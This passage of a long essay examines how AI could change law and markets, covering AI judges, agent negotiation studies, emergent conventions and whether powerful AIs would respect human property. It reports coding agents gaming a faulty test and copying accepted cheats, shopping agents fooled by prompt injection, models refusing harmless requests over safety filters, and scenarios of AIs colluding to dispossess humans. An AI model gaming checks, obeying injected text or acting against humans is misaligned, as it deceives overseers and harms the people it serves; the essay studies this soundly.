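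In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz likewise expects cheaper legal work to let more people defend their rights. Defendants would also have less reason to settle weak claims just to avoid legal bills. Casey and Niblett foresee a catalog of precise commands, but Abramowicz suggests that lawmakers could relax bright-line rules and rely more on standards, because courts could examine each case closely. Poor litigants might finally get the careful attention that applying a standard requires.

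Criminal defendants could lose, however. Abramowicz argues that the American system sets penalties high to encourage plea bargains. A legislature might set a sentence of 20 years, expecting that prosecutors, who can't afford many trials, will usually offer eight in exchange for a guilty plea. If AI made trials cheap, prosecutors could refuse to bargain and seek the full 20. Defendants would serve sentences that the legislature never intended, even though the statute hadn't changed. In this example, the high cost of trials had protected the weaker party, though nobody intended it to.

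### How long a code can current models follow?

All of this assumes that AI can apply a very long code correctly. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models to write a business report that included up to 500 listed words, with each word counting as one instruction. With 500 words, even the best model followed only 68 percent of the instructions, leaving out about 160 words. The models also tended to favor instructions that came earlier in the list. A legal system with that bias would put late additions at risk, such as a hardship exemption won after years of campaigning.

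Newer models do far better. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI software, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The new models did so well with 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list to several thousand. Apart from one dip, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 included 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of a list of 5,000.

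On the longest lists, some models failed in ways other than leaving words out. GPT 5.5 sometimes declined to finish and described the request as impractical. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. Opus refused some lists because certain combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter. A public agency would notice these failures more easily than a missed instruction, but the claimant would still not get a decision.

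A model that scores 99 percent on 5,000 instructions still misses about 50 of them. If a model follows each rule 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow all of 80 rules only 45 percent of the time, and all of 500 rules less than 1 percent of the time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests that measure how often a model follows every rule. In one of them (Eliav, 2026), five models gave almost no answers without a violation once they had 80 rules, however Eliav presented the rules.

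Fitting a word into a report is also much easier than deciding whether a rule covers a case. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) tested whether six open models could judge if a request complied with a list of policies and name any policy it violated. The best model got both right 55 percent of the time, and one about a hundredth of its size reached 53 percent. The strongest commercial models would probably score higher, but a small claims court or a poor tenant might have to rely on a cheap open model.

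Machines, like people, may do somewhat better with simple rules. In a 2026 test by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, models followed instructions about the form of their answers less well when they had to do a second task at the same time, but they followed prohibitions almost as well as before. *BMMS* (2026), a test of whether models comply with obligations taken from public documents, likewise reports that leading models are most reliable with rules that require an outright refusal. This may only be because developers trained the models harder on refusals. But if the pattern holds more widely, a person whose safety depends on an AI system would be better protected by a flat prohibition than by one of hundreds of conditions in a detailed code.

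A second AI may miss the mistakes. Kutomanov cites a 2025 study by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 66 percent of the answers as obeying all ten, but a program that checked each instruction mechanically found that 21 percent did.

### When the judge is a machine

Human judges also depart from the rules, though usually for different reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The human judges were somewhat influenced by sympathy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges'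 Compare to Human Ones?*.

In another of Posner's experiments, human and AI judges had to decide which state's law governed a case, some under a fixed rule and others under a looser standard. The human judges made mistakes under both. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The AI made no mistakes under either. This tentatively supports Casey and Niblett's prediction, because it suggests that a standard may be as predictable as a rule when a machine applies it. But choosing between two states' laws is a technical question, unlike most of the disputes that make standards unpredictable.

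Ordinary language is one source of that unpredictability. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models could reach very different conclusions about how a legal text applied when researchers changed only the format of the question. The models' answers also matched human judgments only weakly to moderately. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues on related grounds that judges shouldn't yet use language models to interpret legal texts. A wealthy litigant could exploit this by testing hundreds of wordings on the model that would decide the claim before filing it. A tenant who wrote a single page by hand, without testing it, could lose because of its wording.

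Machines might make criminal sentences depend less on which judge a defendant gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* gave two fictional cases of rape and violence to three families of models, and compared their sentences with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less. That would protect defendants from an unusually harsh judge, but if the models were all too harsh, defendants would also lose the chance of getting a lenient one.

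Formalism, which means applying legal rules strictly whatever the circumstances, also helps some weaker parties and hurts others. An unpopular defendant with a good legal case should prefer a judge who ignores sympathy, but a defendant facing a ten-year minimum sentence for a small amount of crack needed someone willing to look beyond the rule. Posner points out that law students, too, apply the law rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges.

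The rigidity depends on the model's instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the legal rules against what seemed just in each case. Models told to follow the law mostly ignored justice, and those told to do justice disregarded the rules. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigants made them a little less rigid, but still far more rigid than the humans.

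People may first encounter an AI judge in private arbitration, where Posner thinks AI could spread before it does in the courts. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for resolving disputes. Companies often choose the arbitrator in contracts that their customers never negotiate. A company that wants stricter decisions from human arbitrators has to find individual people willing to make them, but whoever writes an AI arbitrator's instructions could make every decision stricter by changing a sentence.

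## How do present AI agents treat weaker parties?

A customer's AI agent may choose a product and agree on its price before any complaint reaches the company's AI arbitrator. Researchers have begun to study how such agents deal with one another in small markets and games. Some agents are less capable than others or have less to bargain with, so the results give an early idea of what happens to the people they represent. But most of the money in these experiments is imaginary, and companies replace the models every few months.

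*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger simulations, run at Microsoft. Assistant agents ordered meals or hired contractors for up to 100 invented customers, while other agents represented up to 300 invented businesses. An order had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. For example, if a customer values tacos and a parking space at $30 together, paying $14 at a restaurant with parking leaves the customer $16 better off, but paying $14 at one without parking leaves the customer $14 worse off.

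When the market gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But with every model, assistants took the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely took the third. A family restaurant whose software answered a few seconds late could lose nearly all its customers to a worse restaurant with a faster connection.

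Dishonest businesses also did well against some assistants. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and text that imitates instructions to the AI (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored virtually all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection. These models are more than a year old and newer ones may resist better, but customers who can afford only an old or small model might still be easy to exploit.

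### The price of a weaker agent

For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each of them $100 to spend, and had AI agents buy and sell real belongings for them. The employees told Anthropic's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

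For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. They saw the results of all four runs before choosing. A customer in an ordinary market would see only one result and be even less likely to notice a bad price.

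Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no clear effect on prices, so tougher instructions probably wouldn't have made up for a weaker model. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and strangers with more at stake might have watched prices more closely.

The cost of using a weaker agent varies between experiments. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weak agents paid only about 2 percent more than buyers with strong ones when the seller's agent was strong. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found larger gaps in 9,840 negotiations involving nine models. A buyer who knew how well a product was likely to sell bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The table shows how the two split the joint profit when the agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

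| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 47.7% |

GPT-5-mini earned a smaller share of the profit against GPT-5.2 than against a copy of itself, by about 7 percentage points as a buyer and about 10 as a seller.

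General ability was a poor predictor of how well an agent negotiated when the agents came from different companies. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 21 percent of the profit when it sold to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 34 percent when it sold to GPT-5.2. A small firm could therefore pay for a top model and still have the weaker negotiator.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on rules for AI agents, warns that people with better agents could come to dominate everyone else. But it leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality, because agents could also help people against online platforms that already have great power over them.

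### Conventions that nobody chose

A convention among agents could affect everyone who deals with them, while a bad price hurts one customer. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five turns and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Groups using three of the four models settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and groups using the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer.

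Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference. When Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier turns chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which was not a detectable bias in 10,000 trials. By their third turn, agents picked M 56 percent of the time because they responded unevenly to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 percent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 percent of the time.

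Testing these agents one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong. If they had been deciding how to rank loan applicants, the group could have developed a bias against some applicants that no agent had at the start. Larger groups may not be any safer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the majority's influence stayed about as strong, or grew slightly, as groups increased from 20 to 500 agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the effect of size differed between models and wasn't linear.

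Ashery and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always chose the other letter, and found that a few could sometimes overturn a convention. With Llama 3, one among 48 could be enough, while Llama 2 sometimes needed 16 out of 24. This might let a small group end a convention that harmed it, but it would also let anyone who could run enough stubborn agents impose a harmful one. No agent in the naming game cared which letter won, so the game can't show how hard the others would resist if they did care.

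### Do agents find the same Schelling points?

Agents that can't learn from repeated turns have to guess what others will find obvious. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer.

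When told only to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to match a partner, they did as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham. The Nottingham participants relied on cultural associations that the models missed, while the models tended to choose whichever option was in some sense central. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose something arbitrary, such as the first item on a shuffled list.

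A single sentence asking for the most culturally relevant option changed the models' answers enough to bring them up to the human level or above it. Models from the same family also matched one another's answers especially well. If AI agents relied on Schelling points to decide which rules to enforce, people might fail to guess those rules even if no agent meant to exclude people.

The same researchers tested a game in which the players' interests conflicted. Two players divided disks on a board without talking. If they agreed on who should have a disk, that player got its value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of its value. GPT-oss-120B played against students' recorded choices and behaved much like a player who gives each disk to whoever is closer. The students averaged 32 points against it but only 19 against the smaller GPT-oss-20B, although both models scored about 28.5. The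 weaker model's poor judgment lowered the students' scores much more than its own.

### Who gets more than their position would predict?

People in the Aberdeen experiment mostly abandoned even splits once one of them could do better by walking away. AI agents seem slower to exploit a stronger position. In Liang and Xu's game, delay reduced both sides' profits, so the side that lost less by waiting had the advantage. When the seller had the advantage, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13 percent of the profit, but AI buyers got 40 percent. When the buyer had it, the prediction for the seller was about 9 percent, but AI sellers got 29 percent. All nine models split the profit more evenly than theory predicted.

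This could reflect a norm of fairness, clumsy bargaining, or both. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models tended to concede more when in the stronger position and less when in the weaker one. Fairness might explain conceding more when strong, but conceding less when weak looks more like a misjudgment. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that when sellers knew what buyers cared about, the buyers gained and the sellers lost slightly, because the sellers made concessions without getting anything in return.

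Other agents did use their advantages. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), better-informed suppliers made higher opening demands, conceded less and kept more of the profit. In one setting with a moderate gap in information, almost all the talks with purchasers ended without a deal.

Equal shares can also be a way to avoid finding out what each side needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents divided resources for projects with different requirements. They asked for identical amounts in 12.5 percent of rounds, and in almost half of those rounds they did worse than they could have together. An agent that needed most of one resource and little of another would have done better with an unequal split.

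Agents may have learned to compromise from the human negotiations in their training text. One seller's agent in Project Deal proposed to "split the difference" over the folding bike. But Liang and Xu couldn't tell which part of training produced the models' bargaining habits. Whatever the source, a habit that costs the stronger side money is fragile, because a company selling negotiating agents would have good reason to train it away.

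### What do agents do with power over others?

In some games, the stronger side can take from the weaker one more directly. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a model represent three groups, each copy with instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, with two votes per game under each voting rule. By majority vote, the representatives passed 15 of 24 plans, and all 15 left some group worse off than no deal. Each game also included a plan that would have made all three groups better off.

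When every group had a veto, the representatives passed a plan in only two of 24 votes, and both plans helped everyone. The results under majority rule are what one would expect from the agents' incentives, and they resemble Buchanan and Congleton's theory, in which a winning coalition favors its own members. Incentives are a weaker explanation for the failures under unanimity, because the agent that chose the plan often hurt its own group.

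In a later game with a Qwen3 model, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second group's representative asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative decided which plan went to a vote, and it chose one that would give them 77, 33 and 71 instead. The second vetoed that plan, so the first got only 41 points. Another available plan would have given the first 57 points and still helped both of the others.

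Ali then showed the proposer how many groups each plan would help. Agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 to 31 per 60 games. Without that information, the veto had protected the threatened group from losses but seldom got it a better deal.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), some of the weaker agents had no veto. Four agents drew money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120. In the equal version, each agent could take up to $30. In another version, three "peasants" chose first, and a "king" could then take everything that remained. Each round, an agent scored a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left at the end.

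Suppose the peasants take $15 each. If the king takes the remaining $75, it scores 25 and the game ends. If it takes only $15, it scores 20 and the pool refills, so it could score 240 over 12 rounds. Even a completely selfish king should therefore preserve the pool until the last round, as long as the peasants are also restrained.

GPT-4o preserved the pool in all five of its runs with a king. In one run that Borah describes in detail, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as self-interest would suggest. But GPT-4o-mini, as king, took 96 percent of what the peasants left, and the pool collapsed almost at once. GPT-5 never preserved the pool under a king, although it always did so among equals.

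The king, like Hayek's spring owner who could lose customers, had a selfish reason to hold back, but it protected the peasants only when he acted on it. Borah ran each version only five times per model, so the differences between models are less certain than the collapse of the weakest ones.

### Do agents favor their own kind?

None of these games required the agents to choose between humans and AIs. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that language models favor text written by language models. If that text were better, people should prefer it too. People chose GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers over human ones by 167 to 88, but they chose human product descriptions over GPT-4's by 138 to 59. So quality might explain a model's preference for AI-written summaries, but it less convincingly explains the preference for AI-written product descriptions.

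An agent with this preference could put people at a disadvantage even if its decisions didn't depend on whether they were human. If it screened job applications, applicants who wrote their own letters might lose to equally qualified people who had used AI. Many of the applicants who hadn't used AI might be poor or old.

Models also seem to favor AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave a job an AI-related title and kept every other detail the same, and models predicted a salary about 10 percent higher. The result may reflect enthusiasm about AI in their training text, and it is weak evidence that models would side with other AIs in a dispute.

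People often favor their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether AI agents show a similar bias and whether it changes when they believe they are dealing with humans. The paper describes the bias as dependent on that belief. If so, people could gain or lose by how they describe themselves, since an agent often cannot check whether it is talking to a person.

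A preference learned from human writing might fade with different training, but agents could still exclude humans for practical reasons, for example if humans were slow to answer or too weak to retaliate. Researchers can detect the preference by changing what agents believe about a counterpart while keeping the payoffs the same, but to test the practical reasons they would have to change the payoffs.

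### One accepted cheat

Agents can also weaken a rule by copying someone who breaks it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and required the agent to report any task it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing in the wrong answer the test expected.

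When they worked alone, 7 percent of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests. The share that cheated was 4 percent among agents whose record contained only honest work and 94 percent among those that saw an accepted cheat.

Other models were less consistent. In a later experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

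When an agent sees a cheat accepted, it gets both a sign that cheating is allowed and a working example of how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same code with different labels, and found that official disapproval reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated.

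Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the cheat had official approval. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82 percent when it was labeled as accepted.

Cheating also spread without any label. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

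Whether the effect lasted seemed to depend on the agent's memory of the conversation. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

These results support the idea that tolerating one breach can weaken a rule for others, but the mechanism differs from the one in Hadfield and Weingast's market, where buyers stop boycotting a cheat when they expect the boycott to fail. Vaid's agents weren't enforcing anything together, and they had no more to lose by being honest when a teammate cheated.

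Part of the effect looks like a response to incentives. When Vaid told lone agents only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Imitation probably accounts for some of the rest. Vaid compares it to people's tendency to break rules when they see others do so and win approval, which models could have learned from human writing. Training that rewards models for writing code that passes tests could produce similar behavior, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

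The cheating also had no victim, and Vaid's agents had no property and no reason to fear that another agent's breach would harm them next. The experiments therefore can't show whether that fear would make agents defend a weaker party. Vaid also didn't test a carve-out, which changes a rule instead of breaking it. If a law allowed agents to take the property of one named group, an agent that does whatever the record accepts might do so and still respect everyone else's property.

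## Would powerful AI agents keep humans inside their property rules?

Suppose humans own a tenth of the world's wealth but do none of its work, while AIs own the rest and would easily win a war. The humans live on rents, dividends and savings, like the retirees in Hanson's argument. If the AIs took everything, they could put the land and machines to better use without losing any labor they needed.

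Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from far more powerful machines, but then found two reasons why it might. One is that law in a large society works as a promise by nearly everyone to side with whoever is under attack. An AI that robbed a human would have to face all the other AIs, some of them much stronger than itself, and not just its victim.

The promise fails if a majority, measured by power, abandons it together. Grace thinks this is unlikely, first because plotters have to recruit others, and any recruit might report them. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, and each recruit has a 5 percent chance of reporting the plot. A plotter needs 50 recruits, and the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 8 percent. With only ten AIs, the plotter needs five recruits, and the chance rises to 77 percent. Humans would be in more danger if a handful of AIs held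 most of the power.

But AIs could also change the law openly. Legislators don't usually face punishment for proposing a bad amendment, so the risks of conspiracy would do little to protect humans from such changes.

Grace's second reason applies to open changes too. After one successful plunder, everyone will think the next more likely to succeed and will have more reason to join it. The plunderers will then belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities. Some of them may be confident of staying on the winning side, but the first plunder needs a majority, and each AI that fears being the next victim makes a majority harder to form.

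Human societies may be stable for other reasons. Most people wouldn't rob the elderly or the left-handed even if they could do it safely, so kindness may protect those groups more than law does. Grace suggests looking at people whom the majority dislikes, such as criminals and hated minorities. Grace guesses, without having studied the question closely, that these groups do lose property but fare much better than they would without law.

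### Three other rules AIs might settle on

Guive Assadi similarly proposes letting AIs own property, so that they would have something to lose from a general collapse of property rights and therefore a reason to leave humans' property alone. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi doesn't assume that AIs would want to hire humans.

Assadi's main example is Alaska. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because seizing everything in one state would destroy trust in property rights in all the others. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan pointed out that Alaskans would fight and that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in Alaskans' place. The gain would also be small. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, or about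 $3,000 each if divided among some 340 million people.

Assadi's example of what a collapse of property rights can do is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalize industry, requisition crops and end private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. It is hard to tell how much of this the policy caused, because a civil war was under way at the time. The case also differs from one in which AIs seize the savings of people who do no work, because the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from people who were using them to produce things. Seizing those savings would reduce production only if working AIs concluded that their own property was in danger.

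Assadi expects some AI agents to keep humans inside their property rules. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the least capable kind still does useful work. Once it becomes obsolete, it will own property and produce nothing, as humans do. If AIs have already agreed that they may rob such owners, it will be robbed too, so it has a reason to oppose that agreement. More capable AIs that need its labor might also leave humans' property alone, because frightened workers could strike or demand higher pay.

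Filan wasn't fully convinced, because the most capable AIs could rob weaker AIs as well as humans and then run more copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might wreck those computers first. He added that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, so the conquerors would end up having to build more small models.

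AIs might settle on secure property rights for everyone. Assadi examines three alternatives: property rights only for a single dominant AI, only for AIs with superhuman powers of coordination, or for all AIs but no humans.

A single AI that could do everything for itself would need no property system and would have no other AIs to alarm. Assadi thinks such an AI would appear only if AI improved its own software explosively. Whether that can happen depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above one and slows down if it is below one. Assadi reads the noisy evidence as giving about even odds that the number has recently been above one. But past progress also relied on more chips and data, which couldn't grow fast enough during an explosion, so Assadi puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10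 percent.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) contrasts a world dominated by one AI with a fairly stable world in which many AIs compete and cooperate, and perhaps copy themselves in enormous numbers. Humans would have more potential allies in the second world. But a growing population of AIs would also need land and energy, and might resent owners who left these unused.

AIs that were very good at coordinating could agree among themselves to leave humans out of their property rules. Assadi doubts that this would be easy, because even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have secrets or can't commit to keeping a promise. A large gap in ability also doesn't by itself lead to robbery. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people with methods that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his cart. Assadi argues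 that people don't trade with ants because ants, unlike humans, can't understand an offer.

Filan objected that people kill pigs even though a pig seems to grasp that it doesn't want to die, and they aren't deterred by the thought that AIs might one day follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about what might come after them, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Filan observed that most people who work on the risks of AI aren't vegetarians, even though they think all the time about what might come after them, which is some evidence against Assadi's last point.

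The remaining rival, rights for AIs only, requires no special skill. Assadi argues that most natural ways of dividing the world never lead to war, but that enslaving AIs would make the division between AIs and humans dangerous. Slaves in the Third Servile War crucified Roman captives, and in 1804 Haiti's first ruler after independence, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. If humans denied AIs all rights, AIs of every kind would share a grievance. Giving them rights would remove the grievance, though AIs could still tell who was human.

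### Eggs from a hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this line of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI might well come to dominate, or that several might jointly build one successor to pursue their combined goals. They don't expect humans to be safe even in a civilization of many AIs that need property law to live together.

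Their example is a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn. A neighbor who saw him would not consider him a thief or refuse to do business with him. In the same way, an AI could rob humans but deal honestly with other AIs, and the other AIs would have no reason to distrust it. Two AIs dividing up the world would not give most of the Earth to creatures who could do little to resist them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey the mice. The mice make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, though nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end.

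The hen example shows that an agent can rob one kind of victim without looking dangerous to every other kind. But the farmer and the neighbor never shared courts, contracts or a land registry with hens. Humans and AIs would start out sharing all of these, so AIs would have to expel humans from a system already in use. The comparison with mice is poor for a similar reason, since mice can't own property or use the courts. An infant heir might be a better comparison. The child can't defend a fortune or even understand it, yet courts will guard it for years. But judges were once infants themselves and tend to be fond of them, and AIs might have no such feelings about humans.

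Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs might secure agreements with one another by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or supervising the building of a new AI to enforce the agreements. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* adds that AIs with different goals may not need to inspect one another, because if they all discover the same best methods of reasoning, each can predict the others by examining itself.

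Assadi thinks such powers have limits. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. But even imperfect inspection could weaken Grace's argument, in which AIs learn whom to fear by watching how others treat the weak. An AI that could look directly at another AI's intentions would have less need to judge them by how it treated humans.

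### Programs that read each other

A small branch of game theory shows how agents that can inspect one another might behave. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues had programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Game theorists call the result of such a game a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different program.

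The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe from cheats, but two versions with trivial differences in their code will cheat each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls such arrangements "extremely fragile."

FairBot, which is more flexible, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, the statement is true," then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate." If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The FairBots'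 formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that they both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the same derivation to policies that take one another as input.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would not cooperate with DefectBot, which cheats everybody. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot cheats CooperateBot.

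In the table, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. A player who cheats alone gets 3, and the victim gets 0.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against every other program. Its second test checks whether the other program would refuse to deal with a cheat, as an enforcer would. CooperateBot fails that test, so PrudentBot defects against it. This puts CooperateBot in the same position as the peasant whose boycott the elite buyers didn't need.

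Barasz and colleagues defend this with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in the hospital, but almost certainly won't. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and the virus is cooperating, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. They add that it would be worth negotiating with a virus that could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly.

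Humans can sue, strike and sabotage, so they aren't CooperateBots yet. They would come to resemble CooperateBots if nothing they did could affect AIs.

Programs can also protect third parties. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with FairBot. One could similarly write a guardian that cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate both with it and with CooperateBot. The guardian and FairBot would cooperate, but the guardian and PrudentBot would cheat each other. With the payoffs in the table, PrudentBot gets 1 more than FairBot for each CooperateBot it meets and 1 less for each guardian, so exploiting CooperateBots benefits it only if they outnumber the guardians. But Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs like JustBot to arise naturally, so someone would have to build the guardians, or AIs would need their own reason to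 become guardians, perhaps the fear of being exploited next.

The mathematics leaves open what real AIs would do. Barasz and colleagues call their setup artificial, because the programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. They also find it harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to divide a prize, and AIs that robbed humans would have to agree on how to divide what they took. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* attributes to Tennenholtz a theorem that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents. Many of those outcomes would be good for humans, but if humans could secure almost nothing on their own, others could leave them with almost nothing.

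### What would an AI gain?

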